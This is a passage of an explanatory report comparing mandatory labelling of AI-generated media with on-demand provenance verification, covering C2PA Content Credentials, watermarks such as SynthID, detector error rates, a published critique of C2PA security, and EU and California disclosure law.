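# On-Demand Verification and Mandatory Labelling of AI-Generated Content

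## What separates on-demand verification from mandatory labelling?

Generative AI systems produce video, images, sound and text that can pass for recordings of real events or human writing, and there are two main ways to tell people that content came from such a system. Mandatory labelling requires someone, usually a company or publisher, to show a notice to everyone who encounters the content. With on-demand verification, the file carries a machine-readable mark, and anyone who wants to know where the file came from can use a tool to read it. Both now have legal backing. China's labelling measures took effect on 1 September 2025, and the transparency duties in Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act on 2 August 2026, according to *Seeing Is No Longer Believing* (2026), a paper on synthetic images as evidence. California's AI Transparency Act took effect on the same day as the EU duties,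 according to Katz (2026) in *AI Content Must Now Carry a Label. Cameras Are Next*.

### One video, two audiences

Suppose someone uses a commercial video generator to make a twenty-second clip of floodwater breaking through a river wall in a real town, then posts it on a large social platform. A man on a bus looks at it for about four seconds as he scrolls past. A reader emails the same file to a regional newsroom, where the duty editor has half an hour to decide whether to run it.

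When a mandatory labelling rule is followed, the words "AI-generated" appear with the clip, and someone watching it on the platform sees them without doing anything. An editor who receives the clip by e-mail may not see them, because platforms usually put the label on their own page rather than in the file. According to *When Is Content "AI-Generated Enough"?* (2026), the European Commission's election guidelines for large platforms recommend that a label persist when other users share the item on the same platform. The recommendation does not cover copies that leave the platform.

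On-demand verification suits the editor better than the man on the bus. He would have to save the clip, leave the app, find a tool that reads this generator's marks and upload the file, so he will almost certainly scroll on. The editor will take the trouble, and she can learn more than she would from a two-word label. California's law (text published by CalMatters, 2026) requires the hidden mark in a file to convey the name of the AI company, the name and version of the system, the time and date, a unique identifier, and whether the system created the content or altered it. If the mark is dated Tuesday and the wall supposedly broke on Wednesday, she can rule out the clip without further checks.

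Labelling gives people information without their asking, which software engineers call "push", while verification is "pull" because someone has to request the information. IPTC, the news industry's standards body, lists the steps by which a publisher signs its footage so that others can confirm where it came from. The tenth step is an example of pull, in which the consumer "decides to check".

The editor is what security engineers call a relying party. NIST, the US standards agency, defines the term for digital signatures as "a party that depends on the validity of the digital signature process". For AI-made content, it covers anyone who acts on the result of a provenance check, such as a newsroom, an insurer, a court, or a viewer about to forward a clip. That result may be wrong. Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking charity, reported in October that Google's detector had flagged five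 images shared by politicians as "made or edited" with AI, although the people who posted them said they were not. Google then updated the tool.

### What the words mean

A visible label is a notice that a person can perceive without any tool. California's original act called this a "manifest" disclosure, one that a natural person could easily perceive, understand or recognise, and defined "latent" as "present but not manifest" (quoted in Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2026). A latent disclosure is one kind of machine-readable mark, a signal in or attached to a file that software can read and a person cannot see. The mark may be in the file's metadata, the descriptive data stored alongside the picture or sound, or it may be a watermark, a faint pattern embedded in the content itself.

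Lawmakers have used these words loosely. *AI Watermarking* (Fábrega, Bhattacharya and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 43 American and European bills and laws and six other policy documents, most of them from the United States. In some, "watermarking" meant an invisible pattern; in others, it included metadata or every method of tracing content. "Manifest" can also mislead, because in the standard of the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group, it means a signed record inside the file, which a viewer cannot see without software. C2PA's public name for these records is Content Credentials.

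Fábrega and colleagues had far less trouble with "provenance", since nearly every document used it to mean the recorded origin and editing history of a piece of content. A provenance record cannot by itself show that what a file depicts is "true, accurate or factual", as C2PA states plainly about its own product.

Authentic content can mislead, and AI-generated content can be accurate. Genuine footage of a 2021 flood, with a flawless signed record, can be reshared as footage of this morning. A museum's AI-made picture of a Roman harbour can be as accurate as scholarship allows and still deserve its label. Katz describes how a camera that signs its photographs can be pointed at a deepfake on a screen and will correctly certify that it took the picture. The software that reads these records doesn't judge the content either. IPTC explains to publishers that programs that read C2PA data run no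 AI check of any kind. They extract what the creator or publisher put there and confirm that nobody has tampered with it since.

So the editor with the flood clip has to check separately whether the video is a recording and whether the wall broke. A provenance check may show that the clip is not a recording, but the wall may have broken even though the video is synthetic, and she would need to ask the town's fire service about that. *Seeing Is No Longer Believing* also distinguishes records of a file's history from institutional checks on the claim that someone uses the file to support.

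### Displayed or fetched, compulsory or voluntary

Debates about AI disclosure often conflate two questions. The first is whether everyone sees the information automatically or each person has to look it up. The second is whether the law requires anyone to provide the information or companies and creators do so voluntarily. All four combinations of answers exist.

| | Everyone sees it | Each person has to fetch it |
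|---|---|---|
| **A law compels supply** | EU labels on deepfakes; China's explicit labels | California's disclosure verification tools |
| **Companies or creators choose to supply it** | Snapchat's ghost icon; many platform labels | Content Credentials |

The clearest example of mandatory labelling is the EU's rule on deepfakes, which are realistic AI-made or AI-altered images, sound or video that would falsely appear authentic. Article 50(4) of the AI Act requires deployers, the people and bodies that use an AI system professionally, to label them. Article 50(2) separately requires providers, the companies that supply the systems, to mark output in machine-readable form. Viewers can't see this mark just by looking at the output, so it informs them only after someone reads it with a tool or turns it into a label.

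Platforms were labelling AI content before most laws required it. *More Human or More AI?* (2026), a study of how news publishers might disclose AI use, lists TikTok's "AI-generated", YouTube's "Altered or synthetic content" and Meta's "AI Info". Some of these labels rely on uploaders ticking a box to declare that AI made or changed the item. Fábrega and colleagues note that Snapchat lays a small ghost icon over images that its own AI generates. A voluntary label can become compulsory when the same post reaches a country with a labelling law.

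California requires AI companies to offer on-demand verification, but nobody is obliged to use it. SB 1000, which became law on 30 September 2026, requires every company that makes a publicly accessible generative AI system to offer a free "disclosure verification tool". The tool must accept an uploaded file or a web link, and other software must be able to call it, so that users need not visit the company's site. The state previously called this an "AI detection tool". The new name is more accurate because the law requires the tool to report the provenance data it detects in the file.

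The same bill removed a partial labelling mandate from the older act, which had required large AI companies to offer users the option of adding a visible label. The legislature said it was worried that conflicting visible and hidden information damages trust in both the content and the people it depicts. The bill's author, Senator Becker, had also argued that visible labels lead people to assume that unlabelled content is authentic. However, Katz writes that from January 2027 California will still require large platforms to detect standards-compliant provenance data and show it to users.

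Attaching Content Credentials is voluntary, and so is checking them. C2PA describes its aim as "global, opt-in" adoption. According to Katz, as of August 2026, Adobe's Firefly and OpenAI's DALL·E 3 and Sora signed their output by default, and Leica, Sony, Canon and Google sold cameras or phones that could sign photographs. The image generator Midjourney did not attach Content Credentials, and Apple had made no commitment. Katz leads policy at Encypher, a company that builds provenance infrastructure, and has an interest in wider adoption, but an advocate would have little reason to invent these gaps. Voluntary commitments to provide checking tools are also spreading in Europe. *Watermarks Without Verification* (2026) counts roughly 190 signatories of the EU's voluntary code of practice who have committed to providing detection systems.

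Some designs combine a notice that every viewer sees with details available on request. Meta's label shows a short notice and expands when the viewer taps it, which designers call progressive disclosure. Content Credentials may appear as a small "cr" badge that opens the full record. A fair way to classify these designs is by what a viewer learns without tapping. Meta's "AI Info" label indicates that AI was probably involved in making the picture, while the "cr" badge indicates only that a record exists, which might belong to an ordinary photograph taken with a Leica.

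The distinction between how people learn that content is AI-generated and whether the law requires disclosure matters when interpreting the evidence. Whether people notice a label, believe it or grow tired of it depends mainly on how it appears to them, so researchers can learn a good deal about a compulsory label from an experiment on a platform's voluntary label with the same wording. Coverage, the share of AI-generated items that carry a label or a readable mark, depends much more on compulsion and enforcement, so low coverage under voluntary schemes may be a weak guide to what a law would achieve.

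### The chain each approach depends on

For a platform label to inform a viewer, the generator must mark the file, and the mark must survive uploading, compression and reposting. The platform must then read the mark and display a label, which the viewer must notice and understand. On-demand verification also needs a mark that survives, but the viewer must then decide to check and find a tool that reads that particular mark.

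Both labelling and on-demand verification can fail in known ways. According to Katz, the most common failure of Content Credentials is metadata stripping, because uploading a file or converting its format often discards the record automatically, and a screenshot never carries it over. Even when a label is displayed, people often miss it if it sits deep in an interface, as *Signals of Provenance* (2025) found in a study of sighted and blind users. Most of its blind and low-vision participants wanted the notice before the content, so a label placed to suit sighted users may come too late for them. *The Generative AI Paradox* (2026) describes a failure of on-demand verification, which is that some audiences have no accessible tool for checking content.

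The table below uses only invented numbers to illustrate how quickly such losses add up. Each number is the share of cases that get through one link, out of those that got through the links before it.

| Link | Label, casual viewer | Check, casual viewer | Check, newsroom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generator marks the file | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Mark survives | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Platform reads it and shows a label | 0.8 | – | – |
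| Viewer notices and understands | 0.5 | – | – |
| Person decides to check | – | 0.02 | 1.0 |
| Person finds the right tool | – | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| **Reached (product)** | **about 25%** | **about 1%** | **about 50%** |

Each step in getting a label to a viewer succeeds at least half the time, but together the steps leave three in four viewers without the label's information. Among casual viewers, labelling is still 25 times as effective as on-demand verification, which would match it only if they checked half of everything they watched. A newsroom that checks every file gets the information twice as often as the labelled public, even without labels.

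The 25% is an average over many videos. For any single video, the early links either work or fail for every viewer. On these figures, about half of all AI-made videos get a label, and half of the people who see a labelled video take the label in. Nobody learns anything from a label on the other half of the videos. The newsroom's 50% means that the other half of its checks find nothing, which doesn't show that a camera took the pictures. Rijo (2026), in *Google's SynthID Detector gains public access and covers 4 companies*, makes this point about the public checking site that Google launched in October 2026.

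Because labels and checks share their first two links, they tend to fail together. If survival falls from 0.7 to 0.2, labels reach 7% of casual viewers and the newsroom's figure drops to 14%. A check is therefore a poor backup for a label that a platform derives from the same mark. Some labels don't depend on that mark. An uploader can declare AI use by hand, and a generator can print a visible label into the picture, which survives e-mailing but can be cropped out. Neither helps much against someone who means to deceive, because they can leave the box unticked and choose a generator that marks nothing, which reduces the 0.9 in the top row to zero for their videos.

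The newsroom column rests on the generous assumption that a desk can check every file it receives. Google's public site bars bulk queries, as Rijo reports, so a busy desk would need software access, of the kind California now requires, from each company whose marks it wants to read. The comparison depends mostly on two of the invented numbers, the 0.02 for casual viewers who decide to check and the 0.5 for viewers who notice a label and understand it. The later sections give measured values for these links and the others.

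## How does a provenance check work, and what can its answer show?

The meaning of a provenance check's result depends on what the tool looked for, which may be a signed record attached to the file, a watermark in the content or an entry in a company's logs. Some tools look for none of these and estimate from the content alone whether AI generated it.

### One image through a C2PA check

Suppose the reader who emailed the flood clip also sends a still picture of the broken wall, made by an imaginary generator, Fabrikam Text2Image 3.5, at 14:30 UTC on 15 March 2026. The generator and the time come from a worked example in C2PA's *Use of Content Credentials to identify synthetic and non-synthetic content* (2026), a guide for companies that want to mark AI content.

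The generator builds a C2PA manifest when it saves the picture. The manifest contains assertions, which are statements about the file, and a claim, which is a short, digitally signed data structure that lists the assertions. A standard manifest needs at least two assertions, one describing the actions that produced the file and one linking the manifest to that file.

For this picture, the first action is "created". It records the time, the name and version of the software, and a field called "digitalSourceType", where the manifest discloses AI use. The field's values come from a vocabulary that IPTC maintains. Fabrikam's picture gets "trainedAlgorithmicMedia", meaning that a trained model made all of it without using existing media as its main input. A photograph retouched with generative AI gets "compositeWithTrainedAlgorithmicMedia", and a montage with at least one AI element gets "compositeSynthetic".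 A platform that reads the field could give a retouched photograph a different label from a wholly generated one.

The generator computes a hash of the picture and stores it in the manifest's second assertion. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of bits, and changing a single pixel produces a different string. The editor's validator, the software that checks manifests, computes the hash again from the file she received and compares the two. The claim also holds a hash of every assertion, so the validator will detect if somebody has rewritten the source type.

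A forger could alter the picture and compute new hashes, so Fabrikam signs the claim with a private key that only it holds. The manifest includes a certificate with the matching public key, which anyone can use to confirm that the holder of the private key signed this exact claim.

Anyone can also make a certificate, so the validator keeps a list of certificate authorities, the organisations that vouch for signers, and tries to trace Fabrikam's certificate back to one of them. C2PA's *Content Credentials*, the standard's technical specification, requires validators to include the authorities on C2PA's own list and lets users add others. A manifest is "valid" if its structure and signature pass the checks, and "trusted" if the signer's certificate also traces back to an authority on the list.

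Certificates expire, and an authority can revoke one if somebody steals the key. If an independent time-stamping service has attested when Fabrikam signed, the validator checks whether the certificate was valid on that date. Without a timestamp, it uses the current date and rejects the manifest if the certificate has expired.

If a picture editor opens the image in another program that supports the standard, crops it and exports it, the program adds a second manifest. This manifest begins with "opened", points to the original as its "parent" and gives the crop the source type "humanEdits". The first manifest normally stays in the file, so its AI value remains readable after the crop. C2PA recommends adding a manifest only at significant moments such as creation or export, because each one needs a new signature and slows validation.

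The validator can fully check only the newest manifest. Once a picture has been cropped, the file no longer contains the original, so the validator cannot recompute the original's hash. Under C2PA, the editing program instead checks the original on import and records the result, which later validators have to accept. If someone crops the picture in a program that ignores Content Credentials, the next program to sign it implicitly certifies the crop.

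Validation detects changes to the protected parts of the file and to the statements about it, and it shows whose key signed them. But if Fabrikam's software wrote the wrong source type, the manifest would still pass every test. The editor also trusts the authority to have vetted Fabrikam, C2PA to have vetted the authority, and Fabrikam to have kept its key safe.

### The April 2026 critique

Researchers dispute whether C2PA is reliable even at detection. Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues (2026) concluded in *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* that the standard does not meet its own security goals. They analysed the core protocols with formal methods, which use mathematical logic to search for flaws, and ran signed files through several validators. Most of the team works at the University of Maryland, Baltimore County, and one member is at the US National Security Agency.

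They read C2PA as promising that validators can detect two things, tampering with the credentials and changes to the parts of a file that the hash covers. They added three goals they consider essential for any such system: signer and validator should agree on the time of signing, validators should agree with one another, and a change to any bit of the file should be detectable. They judge that C2PA meets none of the five.

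The most serious objection to provenance checks is that signing keys can be stolen or misused. C2PA does not require validators to check online whether an authority has revoked a signer's certificate. After Adam Horshack got a Nikon Z6 III camera to sign an AI image, Nikon revoked the camera's certificate in November 2025. When Golaszewski and colleagues tested the image months later, Adobe's Inspect tool reported the signature as valid and another validator, Verifieddit, reported it as invalid. Neither tool showed that the certificate had been revoked.

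C2PA makes the online query optional because the query can reveal to an observer which file somebody is checking. It also forbids signing software from using the older alternative, a complete list of the certificates an authority has revoked, arguing that such lists are large and slow to download. The critics answer that lists protect privacy better than queries do, and they seem right on this point. Downloading the whole list doesn't reveal which certificate someone is checking, and a validator could fetch it once a day.

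A second objection is that someone can replace the timestamp on a signed image, and validators will then display the new date without a warning. This matters for the flood picture because the editor hoped to use the date to rule out a fake. It also weakens the handling of revoked certificates, because C2PA still accepts signatures made before the revocation and so needs a reliable signing time.

The critics also point out that C2PA's specification lets the hash cover only part of a file, although C2PA (2025) wrote that "any changes to the asset will invalidate the Manifest". Google's Pixel 10 Pro left the GPS location outside the protected part. Golaszewski and colleagues changed the location in a signed photograph, and a validator showed the false location without any warning.

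Some provenance records stop validating when the signing certificate expires. A signed image from a pilot scheme run by Arizona's Secretary of State validated in January 2025 but failed a year later, though nobody had altered the file. C2PA had described a remedy, which is to add a trusted timestamp at signing or any time before the certificate expires. But someone has to remember to add it, and without it an image could stop validating during the 22 months that US law requires officials to keep federal election records.

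C2PA certifies products through a conformance programme. C2PA says the programme holds companies to published security requirements, allows third-party testing and records a security level in each signer's certificate. Golaszewski and colleagues examined version 0.1 of the programme and found that it certified products without technical review. The requirements that C2PA describes in detail are for tools that create manifests, which is consistent with critics' complaint that there are none for validators. A lack of validator requirements would help explain why two certified validators can disagree about the same file.

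C2PA responded to earlier criticism in a 2025 paper, seven months before this study, so that paper is at most a partial reply. It mainly argues that certificates of this kind have protected websites and PDF signatures for decades. The critics accept that the underlying cryptography is sound but object to how C2PA combined the components. They also acknowledge that the Pixel 10 Pro and version 2.3 of the specification include some of their suggestions, but version 2.4, from April 2026, addressed none of their concerns.

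The study shows that these failures can happen but does not estimate how often they do. Most would make a false picture look genuine, or give a genuine picture a false time or place. They do less damage to a record of AI origin, because a company gains little by falsely declaring that its own software made a picture. The critics' advice not to rely on C2PA yet for journalism, financial disclosure or legal evidence therefore applies most strongly to camera records.

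### Privacy

The optional revocation query and the unprotected region, both of which the critics attack, exist to protect privacy. The unprotected region lets a photographer delete a photo's location after signing.

A manifest can hold personal information, such as when and where someone took a picture, on what device and, through an extension to the standard, who they are. For AI content, a C2PA manifest can also store the user's prompt, any reference images and the generation settings. Someone who describes their illness in a prompt to get a picture for a support group might then share the description along with the picture. The specification strongly encourages software makers to let creators control what the manifest includes.

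Later editors can also redact parts of an earlier record. C2PA gives the example of a human rights group that removes the identity of the person who filmed police violence before using the footage. Nobody may redact the list of actions, so an editor cannot delete the statement of AI use and keep the manifest valid, although they can still delete the whole manifest. Kaye and Dixon point out in *Privacy, Identity and Trust in C2PA* that the absence of C2PA metadata can itself lower trust, which disadvantages people who have good reasons to delete it.

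Checking can also expose people. The editor can validate a C2PA signature on her own computer, but OpenAI's service for reading watermarks requires her to upload the file. If the flood footage came from a council employee who would lose their job over it, the editor may prefer not to send it to an AI company.

### Watermarks, logs and classifiers

When a platform resizes a picture, the hash changes even if the result looks identical, and many platforms also discard the manifest. A watermark is in the pixels or the sound, so it is more likely to survive. The most widely used watermark is probably SynthID, which Google DeepMind developed and OpenAI now adds to its images and audio.

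A watermark detector works with probabilities, unlike a hash, which either matches or doesn't. In a simplified design, a secret key divides a picture into 400 small patches and assigns each one "slightly lighter" or "slightly darker". The generator adjusts the patches to follow the key. An unmarked picture will match the key in about 200 patches by chance, with a standard deviation of 10, while a marked one might match in 260. If the company sets the threshold at 240, about one unmarked picture in 30,000 will cross it, and the detector will miss about 2% of intact marked pictures.

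Suppose that recompression blurs some patches and leaves 235 in agreement. The detector returns "not detected", even though an unmarked picture would reach that count by chance less than once in a thousand times. Lowering the threshold to 230 would catch this picture, but about one unmarked picture in 700 would then trigger a false alarm. On a platform that checks ten million unmarked pictures a day, false alarms would rise from about 300 to about 14,000. Companies that run detectors at scale therefore have a strong reason to keep thresholds high and accept more misses.

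Small pictures and short texts have less room for the pattern, which makes it harder to reach a confident verdict. Real image detectors also compare a score with a threshold, but they generally compute the score with neural networks, so their makers have to measure error rates by testing rather than derive them as above.

Provider logs work without any mark in the file, but the company must keep a copy or a fingerprint of everything its users generate. It compares submitted files with this collection. A fingerprint is a compact description that near-identical files share, so it can still match after a file is re-encoded. This tolerance also causes false matches. If a user uploads a genuine photograph and asks for a light retouch, the log will contain the retouched version, and the original might match it. C2PA, which supports fingerprints for finding a manifest separated from its file, recommends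 that a person review each match.

Classifiers are programs that learn from examples of AI and human work to estimate which kind a new file is. Of these methods, only classifiers can flag content from a generator that neither marks nor logs its output. They miss some AI content and wrongly flag some human work, and they tend to do worse on generators that were missing from their training examples. For example, if one picture in ten is AI-made, and a classifier catches 90% of AI pictures and wrongly flags 5% of genuine ones, a third of the pictures it flags will be genuine, and the people who made them may be wrongly accused.

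| Method | What it needs | After ordinary re-encoding | Typical errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed record | A generator that signs its output | Usually lost or broken | Missing records; wrong statements by a trusted signer |
| Watermark | A generator that embeds it and a matching detector | Often readable, but weaker | Missed faint marks; occasional false alarms |
| Provider log | A company that stores its output and lets others search it | A fingerprint usually still matches | Confusion between near-copies |
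| Classifier | Training examples that resemble the file | Still gives an estimate, often a less accurate one | Flagged human work; missed output from new generators |

Companies have begun to combine methods. OpenAI has attached Content Credentials to its images since 2024, and in May 2026 it announced that images from ChatGPT, its coding tool Codex and its API would also carry SynthID watermarks. OpenAI explains in *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) that signed metadata carries more detail, while a watermark can survive things that destroy metadata, such as a screenshot. The company also released a public checking tool in May, extended watermarking and checking to audio in July, and began marking text in the EU in October to comply with the AI Act.

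A signed record and a watermark work better together than either does alone, but the watermark only partly makes up for a lost record. A screenshot removes the signed record, and the editor may then learn from the watermark that an OpenAI product made the picture, but not when or with which model. Pictures from companies that use neither method are as hard to identify as before.

### Reading the answer

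According to *Content provenance*, OpenAI's guide to its checking service, the service returns separate C2PA and SynthID entries for an image, with no overall verdict. In the guide's sample response, the C2PA entry is "detected" and "trusted" while the SynthID entry for the same image is "not_detected". Both entries can be correct, and anyone who looked only at the SynthID entry would miss that OpenAI made the image.

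The most informative answer is a valid record of AI origin from a trusted signer. The editor can conclude that the named company's software generated or altered the picture, and she can tentatively rely on the date. As with the clip, she still has to ask the fire service whether the wall broke. She should also check whether the source type refers to the whole image or only part of it. If the manifest is valid but the signer isn't on the trust list, she knows only that someone with a signing key made the statement, and a person trying to discredit a genuine photograph could have signed a false one.

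A detected watermark supports a similar conclusion with less detail. It does not show how much of the content AI changed, and a detector occasionally detects a watermark in content that has none. OpenAI warns users not to infer a prompt, an account or an individual creator from any result.

A valid record of camera capture should raise her confidence, but less than she might expect, because it shows only that the file was signed with a key belonging to the camera's maker. As the Nikon case showed, the file may still be an AI image, and even a camera that works perfectly can photograph a screen. She should ask for other pictures from the same scene and confirm the place independently, as she would have done before such records existed.

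OpenAI's service can mislead here because its "detected" result covers only manifests that OpenAI issued for AI-made content. A signed Leica photograph and a signed image from Adobe's Firefly generator would both come back as "not_detected" with a "trusted" manifest. The response gives the issuer's name but has no field for the source type, so the editor would need a general C2PA viewer to learn that Firefly made the second image.

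A provenance check can fail for several reasons. According to C2PA, a hash mismatch means that either somebody changed the file or the validator found the wrong manifest. The change may be a forgery, or a platform may have shrunk the picture to save bandwidth. An expired certificate can also cause a failure. Under the specification, software should not display data from an invalid manifest, and any program that does must warn users not to attribute the data to the signer. A failed check is therefore poor evidence of fraud, and finding "trainedAlgorithmicMedia" in an invalid manifest is poor evidence that AI made the picture. When a check fails, it is sensible to ask the sender for the original file.

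A "nothing found" result supports almost no conclusion. OpenAI lists innocent explanations for it, including stripped metadata, a degraded watermark, an older model and content that predates its marks. Its service also cannot recognise output from other companies' systems.

Some invented numbers show how little the editor learns. Suppose she thinks it equally likely that the flood picture is AI-made or genuine. The tool reads one company's marks, that company makes 20% of the AI pictures in circulation, and its marks survive 70% of the time. The tool will then find a mark in only 14% of AI pictures. Treating genuine pictures as always unmarked, the probability that the picture is AI-made after a result of "nothing found" is

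(0.5 × 0.86) ÷ (0.5 × 0.86 + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 0.46.

Her estimate of the chance that the picture is AI-generated has fallen from 50% to 46%. If she had a tool that read every company's marks and caught half of all AI pictures, and it found no mark, her estimate would fall to 33%, still far too high to publish the picture. Both figures assume an ordinary mix of AI pictures. If she suspects someone is trying to fool her, she should assume they chose a generator that leaves no marks and keep her estimate at 50%.

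## What does the law now require of AI companies, publishers and platforms?

Provenance checks work only on files that someone has marked, and platforms cannot base a label on a missing mark, so legislators have imposed four kinds of duty. AI companies may have to put a hidden mark in whatever their systems generate, and may have to supply a free tool that reads it. Whoever publishes the content may have to label it visibly. Platforms may have to check users' uploads for marks and display what they find.

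Most of the laws below combine mandatory labelling with on-demand verification, but they differ on who must tell viewers that a video is AI-generated.

### The European Union

Article 50(2) of the AI Act requires providers to mark synthetic images, video, audio and text and make them detectable as AI-made. It exempts systems that only assist with standard editing or do not substantially alter what the user puts in. Open-source systems are not exempt, but the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain that a company has no duty under Article 50 if it releases only a model or a software component and not a complete system. The Commission still encourages such companies to build marking into their models, to help the developers who turn them into products and must comply.

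The marking duty began on 2 August 2026 for new systems. On 24 July, the EU had published an amending regulation, as Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) records. The regulation gave systems already on the market until 2 December to start marking. The extension did not cover the other transparency duties, according to AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator. So for four months a publisher could have to label a deepfake while the company whose generator made it did not yet have to mark it.

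The Commission reads "detectable" in Article 50(2) as creating an obligation separate from marking, although the article does not mention a public checking tool. The EU's voluntary Code of Practice, published on 10 June 2026, turns that obligation into specific commitments. *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Munch, 2026) reports that signatories commit to making a detection service available and presenting its results in a way ordinary people can understand. They may also add forensic detection, and the code encourages them to teach users how to run a check and interpret the result.

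A company that doesn't sign the code of practice still has to obey the Act, but signing makes it easier to show compliance. The law firm Reed Smith reports that the Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have judged the code adequate for demonstrating compliance. Regulators will focus on whether signatories follow it, according to the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* page.

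Article 50(4) covers visible labels for deepfakes and for text published to inform the public on matters of public interest. To count as a deepfake under the Act, content must resemble existing people, objects, places, entities or events. The flood clip qualifies because the town is real. A photorealistic flood in an invented town probably would not, although a viewer who didn't know the region could find it just as alarming.

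Text needs no label if it has undergone human review or editorial control and someone holds editorial responsibility for publishing it. A newspaper that edits AI drafts can therefore publish them unlabelled. The exception does not cover deepfakes, so the newspaper would still have to label an AI reconstruction of the wall breaking. Deployers must also disclose deepfakes in evidently artistic, satirical or fictional works, but may do so in a way that does not spoil the work.

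The label must be clear and reach people no later than their first exposure to the content. Under the code, signatories also place an icon or label where people will notice it under normal conditions, and embed it in the content unless the interface can overlay it. They can use an EU icon, which comes in three variants. An embedded icon would also reach the duty editor who receives the clip by email.

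Only deployers must apply these labels, and the guidelines' definition of a deployer excludes many of the people who post deepfakes. A water company whose press office generated the flood clip would have to label it, as would a video creator who earns regular income from posting. A private person who made the clip as a prank would not, because the Act exempts purely personal, non-professional use. The European Commission's examples of exempt use include people who make deepfakes in a personal capacity and spread them on social media.

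An earlier version of the guidelines appears to have been stricter. According to the law firm William Fry, that version called for a narrow reading of the exemption and discussed a deepfake of a local politician, shared on social media to criticise the politician's decisions, that seemed exempt only "at first glance". The final version spares ordinary users a legal duty that few would know about, but it also means nobody has to visibly label a realistic fake that starts on a personal account, however far it spreads. The guidelines do not bind courts, and the EU's Court of Justice could interpret the exemption more narrowly.

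Platforms are not deployers either if they only host or transmit what others made. The Commission strongly encourages them to preserve marks and labels and to help people detect AI content, but the AI Act does not require this. The newsroom also does not become a deployer by broadcasting a clip that somebody else generated, though other laws or journalistic codes may require it to tell viewers that the clip is AI-generated.

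The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online intermediaries, covers part of this gap. It requires platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to reduce the systemic risks their services create. One possible measure, listed in Article 35(1)(k), is to prominently mark generated or manipulated images, audio and video that falsely appear authentic, and to give users an easy way to flag them. But the article introduces its list of measures with the words "may include, where applicable", so a platform can argue that other measures deal with the risk. Whether the man on the bus sees a label on a private person's clip depends largely on how the platform assesses its own risks and whether the Commission accepts that assessment.

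Breaches of Article 50 can bring fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, according to Faegre Drinker (2026), a law firm. The limit is the higher figure for large companies and the lower one for small businesses. Under the Digital Services Act, the maximum is 6% of turnover.

### California

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 942* (2024) required companies whose AI generators had more than a million monthly users to offer a free detection tool, embed a hidden mark in images, video and audio, and give each user the option of adding a visible label. Because users could decline the label, the bill did not guarantee that viewers would see one.

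The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 853* (2025) delayed the act's start from 1 January to 2 August 2026 and added duties for other businesses. Two further bills became law on 30 September 2026. SB 1000 rewrote the rules for AI companies, and AB 2713 rewrote those for platforms. SB 1000 removed the requirement to offer a visible-label option less than two months after it took effect. It also ended any lawsuit already filed over conduct that the revised act no longer prohibits, so a company that never offered the option in August or September faces little legal risk.

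SB 1000 removed the million-user threshold, so the act now covers any generator publicly accessible in California. According to the Senate committee's analysis, reproduced by CalMatters, this was meant to reach people who download and modify open-source systems. Where technically feasible, the hidden mark must be extraordinarily difficult to remove and work with recognised industry standards. Minor changes such as cropping, resizing or adjusting the brightness do not trigger the duty. The marking rule does not cover text, which is a large difference from the EU.

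A company can meet the tool requirement by directing users to a suitable third-party tool. It may not keep or share personal information from the files people check beyond what the act strictly requires. When an editor checks the flood footage, this gives some protection to the council employee who filmed it, although the editor must trust the company to obey.

The act exempts systems designed mainly as assistive technology until January 2029. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection reported that Disability Rights California had warned that marking AI voices as synthetic could misrepresent the speech of people who use them because of conditions such as ALS, and could reveal their disability. Anyone who falsely claims the exemption faces a penalty of $50,000 per violation.

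From 1 January 2027, the duty to inform viewers will fall on social media, file-sharing and mass messaging platforms and stand-alone search engines with more than two million monthly users. Under AB 2713, whose text appears in CalMatters (2026), these platforms must detect provenance data in the content they distribute. Their interfaces must reliably show whether that data identifies the content as AI-made, substantially altered by AI or captured by a camera. They must also name the system or device and let users inspect the record. Platforms may not knowingly strip provenance data from uploaded or downloaded content where keeping it is feasible, a rule that addresses the most common way Content Credentials disappear.

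The original rule let platforms meet the inspection duty by allowing users to download content with its provenance data attached. Copyright owners privately objected that this would help pirates. AB 2713 instead lets platforms offer only the provenance data, in a format that people cannot easily attach to an unrelated file.

Platforms may ignore marks that do not comply or interoperate with widely adopted standards. A company's own checking tool could therefore detect its proprietary watermark while a platform shows no notice, unless the company makes the watermark interoperable, as SB 1000 requires.

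It is unclear how much a viewer will see without tapping. The Assembly committee described the plan as displaying provenance labels prominently. *California's Landmark AI Transparency Law Took Effect August 1* (Office of Senator Josh Becker, 2026), whose title gives a start date one day earlier than the statute's, describes the platform duty as letting users inspect content within the platform. The words "reliably indicates" and "clearly and conspicuously" suggest a notice that everybody sees. But the act also refers to making information "available", and a platform might claim that a small icon leading to the full record is enough. If regulators accept this, the man on the bus would see little more than the "cr" badge.

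From January 2027, the 2025 act also bars websites from knowingly offering downloads of generative AI systems that fail to place the required marks. It requires devices first produced for sale in California from January 2028, including cameras, phones and voice recorders, to embed a hidden record by default. The record will state the manufacturer, the device, and the time and date, as far as technology and industry standards allow.

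California's penalty is $5,000 per violation, and each day counts separately. A single continuous breach would therefore cost about $1.8 million over a year. In the EU, a company with a turnover of €2 billion could be fined up to €60 million. The California total would be much higher if courts counted each unmarked file as a violation. Only the Attorney General, city attorneys and county counsel can sue for these penalties.

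### The dispute over California's visible label

Senator Becker wrote both the 2024 act and the bill that removed its visible label. He worried that labels lead people to assume unlabelled content is genuine (implied authenticity) and to suspect labelled content whether or not it deserves suspicion. He also said that the 2024 act described the leading marking technologies inaccurately and did not require companies to use marks that fit common standards, although platforms would have to read only marks that did.

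The Senate committee also recorded a concern that visible labels are easy to fake. ForensicVB, a company that supported the bill, wrote that offenders reportedly label genuine images of child sexual abuse as AI-generated, hoping that investigators will give the images lower priority.

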